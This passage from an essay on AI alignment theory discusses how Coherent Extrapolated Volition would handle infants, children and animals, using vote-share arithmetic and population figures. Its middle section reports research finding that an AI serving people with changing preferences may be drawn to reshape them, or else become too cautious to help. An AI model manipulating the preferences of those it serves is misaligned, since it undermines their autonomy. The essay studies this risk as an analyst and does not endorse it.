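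Yudkowsky revised these rules in the same essay that introduced them. He worried that if every large change needed a compromise, people would be stuck with whatever the programmers had written first, because even dropping the requirement to compromise would take a compromise. He reclassified the rules as features that people might want in a world they had already chosen to live in, and would keep them in the starting procedure only if they didn't block change in this way. A strong enough agreement could therefore remove the protection for Ana's open questions at the first revision, when Ana would be represented by the adult somebody had imagined for her.

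### Protecting the infant and waiting

Under the policy of waiting, the AI looks after Ana's present interests, such as food, comfort, relief from pain and contact with the carers she knows, and asks her about everything else once she can answer. It therefore doesn't have to imagine any adult she might become.

Working out even her present interests takes some judgement. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an observer can't learn both what someone prefers and how rational they are from their behaviour alone, without making assumptions about values. When Ana spits out her medicine, she might prefer to keep the infection, or she might dislike the taste and not know what the medicine is for. Her behaviour fits both explanations equally well. Everyone rightly assumes the second, but they are relying on a view of what is good for infants, even if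 hardly anyone disputes it.

The waiting has a natural end, because Yudkowsky expected CEV to hand over gradually to direct voting as people became wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. Ana could join the voters when she was ready.

Ana's answer would depend partly on the AI, though. In Franklin and colleagues' framework, a person's surroundings, abilities and behaviour all influence what they prefer. People tend to prefer what they find easy, and they often come to like something because they have been doing it. A recommender system that shows someone more of what they clicked on can therefore start a loop that changes their tastes. An AI able to extrapolate Ana's volition would affect her surroundings much more. It might change her parents' work, the town they live in, the stories she hears and the language her toys speak.

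Suppose her chances of the three upbringings were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before the AI started. The AI then unintentionally ends the kind of work that kept families in the villages where upbringing 1 is normal, and the chances become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Her chance of saying yes at thirty falls from 0.59 to 0.29, so the AI has probably changed her answer while waiting for it.

Waiting could even give the AI a motive to interfere. An AI that aims to satisfy the grown Ana could do so by meeting her wishes, or by bringing her up to have wishes that are easy to meet. Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what it would mean for an AI to serve someone whose preferences change. They reported in 2024 that each definition either encouraged influence that people wouldn't want or made the AI too cautious to be of much use. They were considering people who already had preferences, and the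 problem is harder with an infant, who has almost no earlier wishes to compare with the later ones.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences can't be the target for a broadly capable AI, because they change over time and with the situation. They propose that an AI should instead meet the standards that suit its role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them. This suits infants quite well, because a good nurse doesn't need to guess a baby's adult religion, and people already have fairly detailed ideas of what a nurse may and may not do. But infants can't negotiate, so their parents and other adults would have to set the standards. Those adults would disagree about questions such as whether a nurse should pray with the child, much as the imagined Anas do.

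So the AI still influences Ana's upbringing if it waits for her to grow up, but the person who answers will have actually lived that childhood and can complain about it. This helps a good deal when the AI's choices can be undone. Some choices can't wait eighteen years. Stevie's parents had to decide about the implant while he was a baby, because children learn language early and putting off the decision would have mostly settled it.

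### Growing up first

Yudkowsky feared super-infants, and in response he imagined that humankind might one day define a range of acceptable starting minds and require any mind outside that range to grow into it. For example, a six-year-old would have to become an eighteen-year-old before deciding where to go from there. He offered this as something people might choose after the extrapolation, not as part of the procedure.

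Waiting only delays asking Ana. The policy requires her to grow up, whatever she seems to want at six months, and gives her no say over her development until she has grown up. Hardly anyone would object to that, since parents already impose it.

The hard part is defining the mature state. If it means an adult who can reason, understand the facts and live with other people, then devout Ana and secular Ana both qualify. People of any faith could accept that definition, but it doesn't settle the question of obedience. If the definition also requires independence of mind, or having outgrown deference to one's parents, it rules out one of the two Anas in advance. The adults who write the definition will naturally think of themselves as mature, so it may favor people like them.

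Some infants die young, and some people never mature mentally. Joseph Saikewicz lived to 67 with a mental age below three, and a rule that made him wait for maturity would have denied him a say for his whole life. A policy of waiting therefore needs a second policy, most plausibly the protection of present interests, to cover the years before maturity and the people who never reach it.

### How many votes one childhood controls

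How much the treatment of infants affects the collective result depends partly on how many there are. The UN projects a world population of 8.30 billion for July 2026, according to *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*. About 642 million people, or 7.74%, are under five, according to StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World*. If a fifth of them are under one, there are about 128 million infants, or 1.5% of humanity, which fits the roughly 130 million births each year.

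Suppose each person's vote counts equally, and infants are again split evenly between Anas and Bens. Assuming upbringing 1 for all the infants instead of upbringing 3 raises the share of their votes for obedience from 25% to 85%.

| Children whose upbringing the extrapolator assumes | Share of humanity | Change in the total vote |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | About 1.5% | 0.9 percentage points |
| Under 5 | 7.7% | 4.6 percentage points |
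| Under 15 | About 24% | 14.5 percentage points |

The last row overstates the effect, because a fourteen-year-old has already had most of their upbringing and an extrapolator can't assume a different one. For infants alone, the effect would matter only if the rest of humanity were almost evenly divided. For children under five, it exceeds the four-point range within which Yudkowsky hoped to predict how many people would agree on something.

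Averaging over several possible childhoods instead of assuming one makes the effect much smaller, as long as the extrapolator counts Ana's vote as a fraction of a yes and doesn't round it to a whole vote. If all infants were like Ana, changing the weights on the childhoods from equal to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would move the total by a quarter of a percentage point. With rounding, the same change would flip every infant's vote and move the total by 1.5 points.

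Infants' total weight depends on how strong their imagined wishes are, as well as on how many infants there are. If the assumed upbringing gave each infant's adult self feelings three times as strong as other people's, infants would have about 4.5% of the total weight. Assuming a childhood that produces passionate adults would therefore give infants more influence than assuming one that produces easygoing adults.

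Under a badly designed rule, even a 1.5% share could be far too much. One possible bargaining rule makes a randomly chosen person dictator if talks fail. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepted an objection to this from Thomas Cederborg. If 1% of people sincerely wanted to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell were a hundred times as bad as a heaven would be good, a 1% chance of hell would outweigh a 99% chance of heaven. The rest of humanity would concede almost anything to avoid the lottery. Nobody would choose to assume a childhood that produced such people, but the example shows that a small group's influence depends heavily on the rule for combining wishes.

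Infants also make up a larger share of the population in poor countries. Children under one are 3.2% of the population in low-income countries, about twice the world share, according to *Data expressed as a percentage of the total population*, a table Médecins Sans Frontières compiled from UN data. *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* puts the share of people under fifteen at 45.8% in Niger and 11.0% in Japan. If designers from a rich country assumed something like their own upbringing for every child, they would be replacing the future views of a much larger share of Niger's population than of Japan's.

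### Squirrels, wasps and infants

The proposal to extrapolate every sentient being, squirrels included, would greatly change these proportions, since chickens alone outnumber people by more than three to one. It would include any being with more than a negligible chance of being able to feel. The main argument for the proposal is that a civilisation that spread through space while caring only about human wishes might carry wild animals to other planets or create huge numbers of suffering digital minds. If the victims' volitions counted, their wish not to suffer would weigh heavily against this.

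The claim that simple minds can be extrapolated in principle also covers infants. One objection is that a squirrel can't reflect on its values. The reply is that no human can work out their own extrapolated volition either, which is why CEV needs an AI to do it. According to this argument, even a rough approximation would be better than leaving simple minds out.

This works for pain, but on other matters a squirrel, like a baby, would need concepts that the AI has to supply. There may be many ways to give a squirrel an idea of ownership, and they may lead to different views on how to divide a forest.

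Arbital also objects that, after outvoting people, the extrapolated animals might choose a world where they ruled over suffering creatures of other kinds. It gives the volition of an ichneumonid wasp, whose young eat caterpillars alive, as an example of how alien the results could be. It also argues that people who don't care about animals would have reason to resent a procedure that settled the matter against them from the start. Supporters of the wider proposal reply that the wishes of a predator's victims would also count, and would be stronger. On fairness, they say that whoever the AI can harm has a claim to be heard. They concede that trying to include every sentient being could backfire, either because the AI misread the suffering of minds very unlike ours or because opponents reacted so strongly that animals ended up worse off.

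Under the proposal, the AI should also act at each moment on the volitions of those who exist at that moment, including newcomers as they arrive. This is meant to stop it from filling the world with simple digital minds that want something trivial, which it could do if told to satisfy everyone who will exist after it acts. For human children, the rule would avoid counting an infant born the day before the procedure starts but not one born the day after. But it requires a volition for each newborn on the day it is born, when there is least to extrapolate from.

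An adult squirrel is in one respect an easier case than Ana, because it has already grown up and the extrapolator only has to choose a way of improving its mind, not a childhood. But no squirrel has ever developed opinions about property or obedience, so there is nothing to check the improved squirrel against. Infants in every country grow into people who have such opinions, and we can ask those people what they think.
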